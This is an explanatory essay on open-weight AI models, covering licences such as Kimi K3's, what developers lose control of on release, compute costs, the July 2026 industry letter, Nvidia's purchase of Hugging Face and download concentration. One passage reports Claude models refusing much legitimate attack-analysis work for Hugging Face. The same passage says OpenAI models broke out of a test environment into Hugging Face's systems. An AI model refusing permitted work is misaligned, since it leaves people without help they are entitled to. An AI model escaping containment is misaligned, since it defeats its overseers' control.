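# Open-weight AI models: whether they distribute power, and whether a race between states makes them inevitable

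## What is an open-weight model, and what does its developer give up by releasing it?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Examples include Meta's Llama models, OpenAI's gpt-oss and the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3. With a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude, the developer keeps the weights private and sells or grants access to the model as a service.

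Governments, companies and researchers disagree about whether developers should publish the weights of highly capable models. One recurring claim is that publication moves power from a few companies and governments to the public. Another is that competition between the United States and China will produce capable open-weight models whatever any single developer or government decides. Judging either claim requires understanding what a company gives others when it publishes weights.

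### Weights, training and use

A language model is a neural network, a program made of many simple units arranged in layers, with each unit passing signals to the next layer. The weights are the numbers that determine how strongly one unit affects another. Programmers feed the network examples, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights in response to the network's errors, so the programmers do not choose the weights themselves.

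The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review with contributions from over 100 experts, divides this training into two main stages. Pre-training gives the model its general knowledge and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training uses fewer chips and more human labour, and it shapes the model for use, for instance by rewarding the answers that people prefer. In this stage developers also train the model to refuse harmful requests. This refusal training, together with outside controls such as filters on what users type and what the model returns, makes up a model's safeguards. Developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, much of it spent on computing capacity, known as compute. The most capable models at a given time are known as the frontier.

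Training produces a set of files. Running the model, which is called inference, means loading these files into a computer's memory and passing a request through the network. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), the smaller of the two gpt-oss models needs 16 gigabytes of memory, which a good laptop has, and the larger fits on a single data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes. The weights of Kimi K3 take up 1.56 terabytes, enough to fill about twenty such chips, and processing requests takes further memory. Even so, anyone who has the files can run the model without paying to train it.

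Other people can build on a finished model through fine-tuning or distillation. Fine-tuning is further training on new data to change how the model behaves. A hospital might fine-tune a model to write medical notes, and a university might adapt one to a minority language that no large company serves. This requires either the weights or a developer willing to run the training on its own machines. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, so it doesn't require the weights. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have produced highly capable models by distillation from as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation needs a stronger model to learn from, so it cannot directly advance the frontier. But it can let others reproduce some of a model's abilities even when the developer keeps the weights private.

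### Degrees of openness

A developer can choose among several levels of openness between total secrecy and total disclosure. The table follows a scale that Bengio and colleagues use, but merges two of its steps. People usually call models in the first three rows closed.

| What the developer provides | What an outsider can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | Flamingo (Google) |
| An application | Use the model inside that application | Midjourney v7 |
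| A programming interface (API) | Send requests from other software and, with some models, fine-tune on the developer's machines | Claude 4, GPT-5 |
| Weights | Download, run and modify the model | Llama 4, DeepSeek-R1 |
| Weights, data and code, with restrictions on use | Also study and repeat the training, within the licence | BLOOM |
| Weights, data and code, without restrictions | The same, for any purpose | Apertus |

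In everyday speech, "open source" covers everything from the fourth row down. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026), an announcement of Kimi K3, is a typical example. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, is much stricter. Its Open Source AI Definition (2024) requires that people be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. Releasing the weights alone does not secure these freedoms. The developer must also publish the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" one. The developer may keep data private if it cannot be shared, but must still describe the data, including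 where it came from and how it was selected and processed.

Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) presents the view of James Landay, a director of the institute, who wants developers to release the training data as well as the weights, or at least an account of the data thorough enough to audit. He argues that with weights alone, a researcher can only observe the finished system from outside and guess why it behaves as it does. He calls releasing only the weights "open distribution" rather than an open model. His complaint is fair as a matter of science, since nobody can trace a model's cultural assumptions to its training data without knowing the data. It has less force for someone who just wants to run the model on a private server and may not care how it was made.

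A developer that releases a model's files also chooses a licence that sets the terms for using them. OpenAI published gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that permits nearly any use, and added a usage policy. DeepSeek chose the equally permissive MIT licence for R1. Meta's Llama licences forbid certain uses, which is one reason the Open Source Initiative disputes Meta's description of Llama as open source. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, carries a licence the company wrote itself. Anyone may use, modify and sell the model, but a business that sells access to language models must first reach a separate agreement with Moonshot if its revenue, including that of its affiliates, passes 20 million dollars over any twelve months. Products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than 20 million dollars in monthly revenue,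 must display the name "Kimi K3". A company that uses the model only internally is exempt from both requirements.

The first of these conditions is stricter than it may look, because almost every cloud platform reselling models already exceeds the revenue threshold, according to the technology blog Interconnected. K3 is therefore free to a laboratory with its own chips, but most companies that would rent it out to people without chips have to negotiate. K3 also does not meet the Open Source Initiative's first freedom. In *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, a note on his weblog, Willison (2026) credits Moonshot with consistently writing "open weight" in its own materials.

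### What the developer gives up

When a company keeps a model's weights closed, users send every request to machines the company controls. This lets the company do several things that it can no longer do once other people have copies of the weights.

A provider that runs a model on its own servers can log requests, notice a pattern of abuse and connect it to an account. A developer gives up this view when others run the weights themselves. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes the loss as a risk in its own right, because a developer that cannot see misuse cannot know when to respond to it. The paper is a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes its own weights. The developer also loses control over the labelling of AI-generated text and images. A provider can add a hidden mark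 to everything its service produces, but someone running the weights on their own computer can leave the mark out.

A provider can also check customers' identities, turn people away, limit how much each customer uses, and close accounts. Published weights are available to everyone at once, and Tse and colleagues stress that the release mechanism cannot admit some people and exclude others. Licences work against firms that a court can reach and that have something to lose, but a fraudster with the files can ignore them.

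The developer also gives up the ability to correct every copy of the model. When researchers find that a closed model gives dangerous advice, or that a certain phrasing defeats its safeguards, the provider changes the model or its filters and every user gets the new version the same day. The developer of an open-weight model can publish an improved version too, but cannot make anyone install it. Other developers may already have built the flawed version into their products, and anyone who prefers the old behaviour can keep the old files. Downloaded weights also come without the filters that surround a hosted model. They include only the safeguards trained into them, which users can try to train away. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that if attackers fine-tune the models for harm, OpenAI can neither add protections nor revoke access.

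Finally, the developer gives up the ability to withdraw the model. Hugging Face and similar sites can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues think this is a real obstacle for casual users, but a determined user will find a copy that somebody stored or posted elsewhere. A closed model can still be withdrawn. In 2026, according to Stanford HAI, an export-control order from the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, fully offline. The order worked because one company controlled the weights. A similar order could not have withdrawn the copies of Llama or DeepSeek-R1 that people already had on their own disks.

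Closed developers have only limited control over how their models are used. Tse and colleagues note that customers can sometimes use a closed provider's fine-tuning service to override safeguards, and that providers see little of what customers do with the output. Thieves could also steal the weights, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025. An open developer, for its part, usually keeps its training data, much of its code, its staff and its chips, and it decides whether to release the weights of each new model.

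### Why release works in one direction only

A developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time, but it cannot take them back afterward. Tse and colleagues call releases "one-directional" and treat this as a defining feature of the risk.

Waiting has value because a company can publish weights later but cannot withdraw them once they are out. A company that holds its weights back for three months can still choose whether to publish them, and it will have learned something in the meantime. If it publishes at once and a serious danger comes to light in the second month, it is too late to do anything about that model. But delay also keeps the model from everyone who would have used it in those months. Z.AI tried to get some of the benefits of both with its model GLM-5.3. It had vetted security partners test the model first, then offered wider access through an API, and published the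 full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

Users can see the developer's inability to withdraw a released model as a guarantee of access. A government cannot withdraw it by pressuring the developer, and neither can a new owner who wants to raise the price. Landay reads the Commerce Department's order as a preview of how access to closed models could become a bargaining chip in trade disputes. A hospital or ministry running downloaded weights is less exposed to that risk. The user's security and the developer's loss of control both result from many people having copies of the weights, so it is hard to see how a release could provide that security without that loss.

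### From GPT-2 to Kimi K3

The practice is older than the present argument about it.

- 2019: OpenAI published GPT-2, a text-writing model, in four steps, from a version with 124 million parameters in February to the full 1.5 billion in November. The pauses left time to study possible misuse.
- 2023: Meta released the first two generations of its LLaMA models, which did much to turn open weights into a subject of wide interest.
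- January 2025: The Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, which works through a problem in written steps before it answers. On a number of standard tests it performed comparably to o1, a closed OpenAI model.
- August 2025: OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2.
- July 2026: Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, launched Kimi K3 on its own service on July 16 and published the weights on July 27. With 2.8 trillion parameters, K3 is roughly 1,800 times the size of the full GPT-2.

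Open-weight models drew closer to the frontier over these years. The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Bengio and colleagues put it at less than a year in early 2026, based on prominent benchmarks.

### The power claim and the inevitability claim

The power claim is that releasing weights moves power from a few companies and governments to the public. Tse and colleagues list a version of this among the benefits of openness, saying that open weights spread the capacity to develop, govern and profit from AI beyond a small group of incumbents. Landay favours openness but doubts that releasing weights alone would spread power. If "open" only means downloadable, he expects the "same concentration of power, different flag". Both sides are arguing about how publishing weights changes who can do what.

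The inevitability claim is that competition between states will produce capable open-weight models whatever individual actors choose. A more modest version of it appears in the history of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in stages in 2019. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, but it knew of no public release of a model as large as the full version. By the time OpenAI released the full version in November, others had released larger models, and OpenAI acknowledged that motivated actors can replicate language models even if the developer doesn't release them. Withholding the full version delayed public access to a model of that size by months. This is weak support for the inevitability claim, since GPT-2 was tiny by present standards and rivalry between states had no visible part in the episode.

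Open-weight models may distribute power, and they may be inevitable, but neither claim implies the other. If Chinese companies kept publishing frontier weights every few months and no policy could stop them, open-weight models would be inevitable. The public might still gain little power if only the owners of large data centres could run the models, or if closed models kept a lead that matters. Even if every release shifted influence towards small firms, universities and poorer countries, releases might depend on a handful of companies, each of which could stop next year. People could keep using existing copies, but these would become outdated.

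In public debate, people often move from one claim to the other, as when someone says that open models are coming anyway and so we should welcome them. But neither claim implies the other, and they rest on different evidence. Whether open models distribute power depends on who runs them and what those users gain. Evidence about their inevitability includes how much it costs to train a frontier model and what companies and governments want from publishing one.

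For a developer deciding whether to release a model, the question of whether the release distributes power is tied to the question of whether it is inevitable. Researchers measure the danger of a release by its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what closed models, existing open models and other tools already allow. If an equally capable open model is already out, or certain to arrive next month, the marginal risk of one more is small, but so is the marginal benefit. A developer that justifies its release by saying someone else would have published an equivalent model cannot also claim that the release gave the public much power it would otherwise have lacked.

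## What power does a released model give its users, and what power stays with the owners of computers?

Publishing a model's weights lets other people run the model without asking its developer, but it doesn't change who owns the chips needed to run it. Supporters of release stress that users can drop a supplier, look for a cheaper one, keep the model for good, alter it and examine it. Sceptics answer that users still need computing capacity, skilled staff and, before long, a newer model, and that a few companies control most of the supply.

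### The July 2026 letter and its signatories

On July 24, 2026, while the White House was debating how to respond to advanced Chinese models, a group of technology companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight AI. They argue that a start-up, a university or a factory can't afford to train an advanced model but can download one. It can then run a small, cheap model for routine work and pay frontier prices only for the hardest tasks. They also argue that companies offering and adapting the same models compete with one another, and that this competition extends to chips, cloud services and applications. A customer with its own copy also controls its own data and keeps the improvements it makes.

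The signatories concede that a developer cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they argue that defenders against cyberattacks need capable models too. They ask the government to widen access to compute for start-ups and researchers, to invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also ask policymakers not to treat ordinary distillation as theft.

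In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, published the essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* alongside the Llama 3.1 models. He compared Llama to Linux, the free operating system that displaced many companies' proprietary ones, and argued that openness would keep power over AI from being concentrated in a few companies. He also said that openness served Meta's own interests. Apple controlled what Meta could offer on iPhones, and Meta didn't want to depend on a rival's AI in the same way. Because Meta made its money elsewhere, giving models away would not undercut its revenue.

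The signatories of the 2026 letter also have business reasons. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, counted 25 companies and groups on the first day and noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the leading sellers of closed models, were missing. OpenAI backed the letter within two days, according to Semafor's *Tech leaders back open-source AI* (2026), and Google joined later. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, has since reported more than 200 signatories, but Anthropic is not among them. The last column of the table is an inference from what each kind of company sells.

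| What the company sells | Examples among the signatories | What it gains from open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia, AMD, Intel | More customers who run or adapt models themselves |
| Servers and cloud computing | Dell, Amazon, Microsoft, CoreWeave | Models to run for customers without paying to train them |
| Access to other developers' models | Together AI, Fireworks AI, Baseten | The product itself |
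| Business software | Palantir, ServiceNow, Databricks | Cheaper models and a stronger hand with closed suppliers |
| Capital for start-ups | Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator | Lower starting costs for the companies it funds |

Mozilla, the Linux Foundation and the research group EleutherAI also signed, though they have no comparable product to sell. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (Artzi, 2026) observes that OpenAI and Anthropic have a reason to oppose open models, which threaten their valuations. Artzi counts his own profession among the interested parties, since academic research like his depends on open models. He is a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, and he says he deliberately leaves Google out of the essay. A company can profit from a correct argument, so the signatories' motives are little help in judging the letter. It matters more that the letter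 commits them to very little. No signatory promised to release a model, and OpenAI could sign while keeping its best models closed. The signatories want the government to widen access to compute, but the chip and cloud companies among them offer no cheaper compute of their own.

### Leaving a supplier

A company that builds its product on a closed model depends on the model's owner for price, quality and continued service. In September 2026, The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* reported that OpenAI would withdraw its models from the coding tool Cursor in November. SpaceX had bought Cursor's parent company, and OpenAI said it couldn't be sure that SpaceX would respect the contract. A supplier can also make a service worse without withdrawing it. Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* describes a policy that let Anthropic silently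 degrade some answers for users who seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers protested. Konwinski, a co-founder of the software companies Databricks and Perplexity, objects less to the decision than to Anthropic's assumption that "the decision was theirs to make".

Open weights weaken a closed supplier's hold even over customers who never switch, because a supplier has less room to raise prices or impose new conditions when its customers could quickly move to a downloaded model. How much this helps customers depends on how good the open model is. If it handles nine tenths of a customer's work well enough, the closed supplier can charge a premium only on the remaining tenth. But if it fails at the one task the business depends on, the customer cannot credibly threaten to leave.

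Switching models also takes more work than replacing one file with another. A layer of software between the user and the model, often called a harness, gives the model access to files and tools and stores what it has learned about the user. *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (Krikorian 2026) argues that power is shifting from models to this layer, and that the large laboratories are closing it off. It compares their customers to farmers who own their tractors while the manufacturer controls access to the software. Krikorian is the chief technology officer of Mozilla, which signed the letter, so he is pointing out the limits of a policy he supports. Landay, writing for Stanford HAI, makes the related point that the longer people use a closed service, the more of their history it holds and the more they lose by leaving.

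Krikorian advises developers to store accumulated records in portable formats and to keep a second model ready for use. A company that does neither may be able to download a replacement for the model but not for three years of stored context. Publishing weights does not help with that problem, which calls for open harnesses or rules that let customers take their data with them.

### Competition among hosts

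One company decides who may sell access to a closed model and at what price, whereas any company with suitable chips can offer an open-weight model. Hosts of an open-weight model all sell the same product, so they can compete only on price, speed and reliability. In theory, this competition pushes the price down towards the hosts' costs, mostly chips and electricity, and leaves little for the developer who paid for training.

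Kimi K3 fits this theory poorly. On the day Moonshot published the weights, Willison found seven hosts offering K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access. Most charged the same as Moonshot, which was 3 dollars per million tokens (words or pieces of words) sent to the model and 15 dollars per million returned. One day is too short for a price war, so the matching prices alone show little. But the K3 licence could plausibly explain them, because it requires large hosts to reach an agreement with Moonshot before selling the model. Reuters reported in *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing* that Moonshot was asking the three companies for up to 30 percent of their revenue from K3. The talks were at an early stage, and Reuters relied on unnamed sources.

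A revenue share of this kind sets a floor under the price. Suppose serving a million tokens costs a host *c* dollars and the host charges *p*. After paying Moonshot 30 percent, the host keeps 0.7*p*, so it breaks even only when

0.7*p* = *c*, or *p* ≈ 1.43*c*.

Because of the licence charge, hosts cannot sustain a price less than about 43 percent above the cost of serving the model, however hard they compete. The permissive licences on DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss contain no such charge, so competition can push prices for those models lower. How far prices fall therefore depends on the licence as well as on the release.

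Even under the most permissive licence, the price of using a model depends on the cost of computing. Chips and models are what economists call complements, goods that people use together, so when a free model replaces an expensive one, demand for chips usually rises. Artzi suggests that Nvidia gains when many organisations train and run models and none is strong enough to design its own chips. Google designs its own with the chip company Broadcom, but small hosts have to buy theirs. Krikorian cites an estimate by Mozilla that open models account for about a third of the world's AI work but about 4 percent of the revenue. Developers' low revenue could mean large savings for users, or the money could be going to the owners of chips and software instead.

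### Access that lasts

A hospital that has downloaded a model's weights is protected against changes in the developer's prices or policies, and it can keep working through a network failure. Running a model locally also avoids the delay of sending data to a data centre and back. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) gives the example of a search and rescue drone with a small model on board, for which a delay of even a few tens of milliseconds would be unacceptable.

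Holding the weights also frees the user from the developer's rules about individual requests. After OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face's staff first asked two Claude models to help investigate. Brookings recounts that the models refused much of the work because their safeguards did not distinguish between analysing an attack and launching one. The staff then turned to a version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, and got useful results. Hugging Face still had access to the closed models, but their provider had decided in advance which kinds of work they would do, and that decision didn't suit an unusual but legitimate case.

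People who rent an open model from a host have a weaker version of this independence. The host can drop the model, raise the price or set its own conditions. Databricks, for example, forbids its customers to use the Kimi models it hosts, or their output, to build a competing product or AI system, a restriction similar to those that closed developers impose. A government can also put pressure on the host. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* points out that American officials would find it easier to prohibit a contract with Moonshot than a download of its files, so the K3 licence makes rented access easier to cut off. A renter can at least look for another host, which a customer of a closed model cannot do.

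A permanent copy also becomes outdated, because it contains no information about events after its training and its abilities stay the same while newer models improve. For translating letters or sorting records, that may not matter for years. A software company whose competitors use this year's best model will be at a disadvantage much sooner, and it will need another release.

### Adaptation and outside scrutiny

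Anyone with the weights can fine-tune a model to suit local needs and customs, such as what counts as polite. Landay worries that a few laboratories, working mostly with their own data and in their own languages, build one culture's assumptions into tools that everyone else uses. Open weights let other communities adjust these tools without the developer's permission.

A community that wants to fine-tune a model to write well in its language needs good text in that language, people who can judge the results and engineers who know how to train models. The result also depends on what the developer put into the original model. If the original training data contained little of the language, a small amount of further training may improve the model's style without giving it much knowledge. Since developers rarely disclose that data, the community may discover this only after paying for the fine-tuning.

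With a model's weights, a researcher can record what happens inside the network while it runs, repeat a test on the same model a year later, and retrain the model to see how easily its behaviour changes. Users of a closed service can do little of this, and the provider may replace the model halfway through a study. Brookings contrasts open models, which anyone can examine, with closed models, whose inner workings only the developer's staff can see. Releasing the weights transfers power to outsiders, because they no longer have to trust the developer's description of its product.

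Landay's objection to weights without data still applies, because Nvidia lists as undisclosed the size of K3's training data and how it was collected and labelled. Many departments also lack the cluster needed to study K3 at full size, though a doctoral student can examine the inner workings of a small model on a single chip.

### How many chips a large model needs

The memory a model needs follows from its size. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot AI publishes the weights in a compressed format that uses four bits, or half a byte, for most of them:

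2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes.

A data-centre chip with 141 gigabytes of memory can hold about a tenth of this, so the weights alone would fill roughly ten chips. The actual files are larger, at 1.56 terabytes, and need twelve. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* explains that part of the difference arises because some components are not compressed to four bits.

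For each token, K3 uses only a few of its many sub-networks, which together with the shared parts of the model come to 104 billion parameters. This greatly reduces calculation but doesn't reduce memory in the same way, because the selection changes from token to token and the whole model has to be ready. Each conversation also takes up memory. SemiAnalysis reports that Moonshot recommends installations of 64 or more chips for serving K3. Chips of this class cost tens of thousands of dollars each, so a recommended installation costs millions, excluding electricity and staff. The analysts Reuters cites expect few customers to run K3 on their own machines.

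A model with 8 billion parameters in the same format needs only 4 gigabytes, which an ordinary laptop has. The laptop's owner can run the model without a network connection or an account.

Changing a model takes more memory than running it. A common method of fine-tuning all the weights needs about 16 bytes per weight, because the computer has to store the weights at higher precision, along with the corrections to them and a record of earlier corrections. The small model therefore needs 128 gigabytes, which nearly fills a single 141-gigabyte chip. K3 needs about 45 terabytes, or more than 300 chips. Other methods need less memory because they leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of additional ones, but the computer still has to load the original weights.

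Who gains power from a release depends largely on the model's size. Individuals, schools and small clinics can run an 8-billion-parameter model themselves, but K3 is within reach only of cloud companies, large firms, governments and a limited number of universities. Everyone else can rent K3, though they then depend on a host. Almost any business can afford the price. At Moonshot's rates, sending a million tokens and receiving 100,000 costs 4.50 dollars. The most capable open models are also among the largest, so people who can run a model entirely on their own usually have to settle for a weaker one.

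### The same weights with a thousand times the compute

Releasing a model gives organisations that run it answers of the same quality, but it doesn't reduce the differences in how much work their computers can do. Suppose two organisations download K3 on the same day. One owns 64 chips and runs a single installation, while the other owns 64,000 and runs a thousand. In the time the first takes to review a thousand contracts, the second can review a million.

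Quantity can also buy better results. Imagine a hard programming problem that K3 solves once in every hundred attempts, and a quick test that shows whether a solution works. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99^*n*.

If one attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, a thousand independent attempts have a chance above 99.99 percent of succeeding at least once. An organisation that can run a thousand attempts in the time a smaller one runs a single attempt would almost certainly succeed, while the smaller one would probably fail, though they use identical weights. This calculation favours the larger organisation because it assumes that attempts are independent and that a success can be recognised. A model that lacks some necessary piece of knowledge may fail in the same way every time, and no quick test can pick out the best of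 a thousand draft policies. The advantage is more realistic where answers are easy to check, as in much of programming and mathematics.

The inequality matters when users are competing with each other. A clinic that writes notes for 200 patients a day gains from a released model even if a company elsewhere can write 200,000 notes, because the clinic needs only enough compute for its own. But when two firms compete to spot the same trading opportunity, the faster one takes the profit, so the smaller firm may gain very little from a model as good as its rival's. The economic argument in the July letter is mostly about users like the clinic, while worries about concentrated power are mostly about contests, including the political and military ones in which people hope that widely shared AI would protect them from tyranny.

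Release can even widen some gaps in power. A cloud company with many chips but no first-rate model of its own cannot use those chips to run one until somebody publishes it. The company can then run the model on a scale that no university could match. The developer loses some power, as supporters of release would expect, but much of it goes to another large company.

### Money, staff and the next model

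David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West made the best-known academic version of this objection in their 2024 *Nature* paper, *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*. They examine what openness changes about each component of AI, including models, data, human labour, software frameworks and compute. They accept that open releases can make systems more transparent and let people reuse and extend them. But they argue that even the most open systems do not by themselves create a competitive market, because a few large companies still control the other components. They add that openness can strengthen those companies. For example, when outside developers improve Meta's free framework PyTorch, the standard software for building neural networks, their improvements fit directly into Meta's own systems.

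The paper appeared when open models were further behind closed ones than they are now, but its argument doesn't depend on that gap. Even if an open model matched the best closed models, it would still need chips to run on and a company able to pay for its successor.

Artzi argues that large open models, unlike open-source software, need funders, who will expect something in return. Volunteers can improve Linux in their spare time with little besides a computer, but training a large model takes more hardware and energy than they can supply. Konwinski says the full cost of training a new version of a frontier model runs into billions of dollars, well above the hundreds of millions given in the *International AI Safety Report*, though he provides no breakdown. Artzi adds that if open developers save money by distilling closed models, the closed companies are paying part of the open developers'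 costs. US officials have accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, while Moonshot attributes K3's performance to its own changes to the model's architecture.

Whoever pays for the next model also decides whether to publish it and on what terms, and those terms can change quickly. According to Interconnected, Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed. The K2 model of July 2025 had a licence that asked large commercial users only to display its name. A year later, the K3 licence required large hosts to negotiate a contract. K2's users can go on using it as before, but they had no say in the terms for K3. Because models age within a year or two, developers keep considerable power over users of released models by controlling what comes next.

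However, several developers publish weights, so users don't depend on any one of them. If Moonshot stopped publishing, users could move to a model from Z.ai, Mistral or Nvidia. Their dependence on the group becomes serious only if most of these developers stop at about the same time. That might happen if they all faced the same financial pressure, and Reuters reports that Alibaba too has begun to seek a share of revenue from the major users of its new open model.

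### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

People also have to find and download the models, and most of them use one website, Hugging Face. More than 18 million people use the site to share over 3 million models and 500,000 datasets, and more than 200,000 companies use it to choose, adapt and deploy AI. On September 3, 2026, Nvidia, already the site's largest contributor of open models and data, announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion.

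Nvidia, the most valuable company in the world, agreed to buy Hugging Face. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that Hugging Face would remain open to every model developer and continue to support rival chips and clouds. Users will not need Nvidia's chips to build on the site or deploy models through it. An analyst quoted in Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) thought Hugging Face probably needed a richer owner to grow. HotHardware's *It's Official* recalled that Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, had earlier called the concentration of power "the biggest risk in AI".

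Huang's promise rules out the crudest abuse but leaves room for subtler ones. Commenters quoted by The Indian Express pointed out that Nvidia could arrange for models on the site to run fastest on its own hardware without forbidding anything. The owner of such a site also decides which models appear first in a search, which software the site recommends and which chips its engineers support on the day of a release. Users could override all these choices, but many will accept the defaults. Rival chipmakers, who use Hugging Face to test and promote their products, would also have to share their plans with a competitor's subsidiary.

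Nvidia expects to complete its purchase of Hugging Face in the first half of 2027, and the US Department of Justice is asking questions about the deal. According to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, officials want to know whether Nvidia would capture a fundamental distribution point for AI. They have also looked at Nvidia's December 2025 purchase of SchedMD, whose open-source software helps run supercomputers. Nvidia promised continued open access in that case too. The report relies on anonymous sources, and inquiries like these often end without action.

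Open weights offer some protection here, because millions of people may copy the files and no website's owner has exclusive control of them. If Nvidia treated developers badly, they could post their models elsewhere, and Moonshot's page for K3 already links to ModelScope, a Chinese site similar to Hugging Face. Moving the audience would be harder. Developers upload to Hugging Face because users look there, and users look there because developers upload to it, so a rival site would have to attract both at once. Nvidia already sells the chips that most AI developers use, and with this purchase it would also own the main place where they publish and find models. This is an awkward result for an industry whose leaders had just signed a letter about spreading the gains of AI widely.

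### Proposals for a research commons

Konwinski accepts that compute, talent and the best models are gathering in a few closed laboratories, but he doesn't think openness "at all costs" is the answer. He proposes a research commons of one or more institutions that would bring leading scientists together and give them frontier-scale compute, access to the best models and operational support. Governments, philanthropists and willing companies would pay for it, and researchers could work near the frontier without joining a private laboratory. Landay also looks to universities, because they can commit to projects that outlast a product cycle and publish work for others to check. He wants them to build leading systems themselves instead of studying somebody else's through an API.

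This proposal addresses more of the sceptics' objections than release alone. A commons with its own chips could train the next model, publish the data along with the weights, and continue doing so even if a company such as Moonshot changed its policy. It would also give outside researchers enough compute to study a model as large as K3.

The weak point of Konwinski's proposed commons is money. He compares the present to the early internet, when engineers such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee kept the basic protocols open and industries grew on top of them. But those protocols were rules that anyone could adopt at almost no cost and that remained useful for decades, whereas a frontier model is very expensive to train and soon needs replacing. Konwinski admits that even a well-funded commons would not match the budgets of the largest laboratories, and he hopes that scarcity would push its researchers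 towards ideas the laboratories overlook. That may happen, since much of modern AI grew out of published research. But it would advance science more than it would counterbalance the companies, and the commons would still have to buy or borrow its chips from the same few suppliers.

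## Who has gained from open-weight models so far?

Nobody has a full record of who runs open-weight models, because people who have the files don't have to report how they use them. Researchers rely on partial records: downloads from Hugging Face, traffic through the marketplace OpenRouter, prices, and the models that scientists name in their papers. These records suggest that many users have gained cheaper or freer access to AI, while the most popular models now come from a few Chinese companies instead of a few American ones.

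### Counting downloads

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) tracks weekly downloads of 851,000 models on Hugging Face from June 2020 to August 2025, about 2.2 billion downloads in total. Four of the nine researchers work for Hugging Face, and the team could use the company's non-public logs.

Raw download counts are misleading because a lot of software fetches models automatically. For example, testing vLLM, a popular program for running models, triggers a download of OPT-125M, an old Meta model that hardly anyone uses. The team therefore counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads. In most of the analysis, they also ignored downloads made more than a year after a model's creation. This last filter removes a lot of noise, but it also excludes downloads by users such as a school that sticks with a two-year-old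 model because it works well enough, and it favours developers who publish often.

Longpre and colleagues also had to decide who to credit when somebody downloads an adapted model. If a hobbyist compresses a model from Alibaba's Qwen family and 10,000 people download the compressed version, the downloads could count for the hobbyist or for Alibaba. They credit the original developer in their charts of market share over time, but in their ranking of countries and developers they credit whoever posted the file.

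### Two measures of concentration

Economists often measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). It is the sum of the squared market shares of all *n* suppliers:

HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ².

If one developer has every download, the HHI is 1. If ten developers have a tenth each, it is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. Squaring the shares gives large developers extra weight. If three developers have 50, 30 and 20 percent of downloads, the HHI is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, and the largest developer contributes about two thirds of that.

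The Gini coefficient, best known as a measure of income inequality, here measures how unequally downloads are divided among all the participants. It is the average difference between two participants' downloads, divided by twice the mean number of downloads. It is 0 if every participant has the same number of downloads and approaches 1 as one participant gets them all.

The HHI and the Gini coefficient can disagree sharply. If two developers each have half the downloads, the HHI is 0.5 and the Gini coefficient is 0. If 98 hobbyists then upload models that almost nobody downloads, the HHI stays at about 0.5, but the Gini coefficient jumps to about 0.98. The HHI is more useful for judging whether open-weight models distribute power, because it tracks how much the leaders dominate, while a high Gini coefficient may only mean that publishing a model has become easy.

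### From Google and Meta to hobbyists, and then to China

Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40 to 60 percent of downloads of open-weight models, and the hundred most popular developers for more than 90 percent. Most of these models were small programs that classify or search text and images. Then Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, was released, and many amateurs trained and shared add-ons for it that produced particular artistic styles. The share of downloads going to developers outside the top twenty rose from a fifth to more than half. Companies' share fell from 69 percent in the years up to 2022 to 37 percent in 2025, while the share going to individual developers with no stated affiliation rose from 17 to 39 percent.

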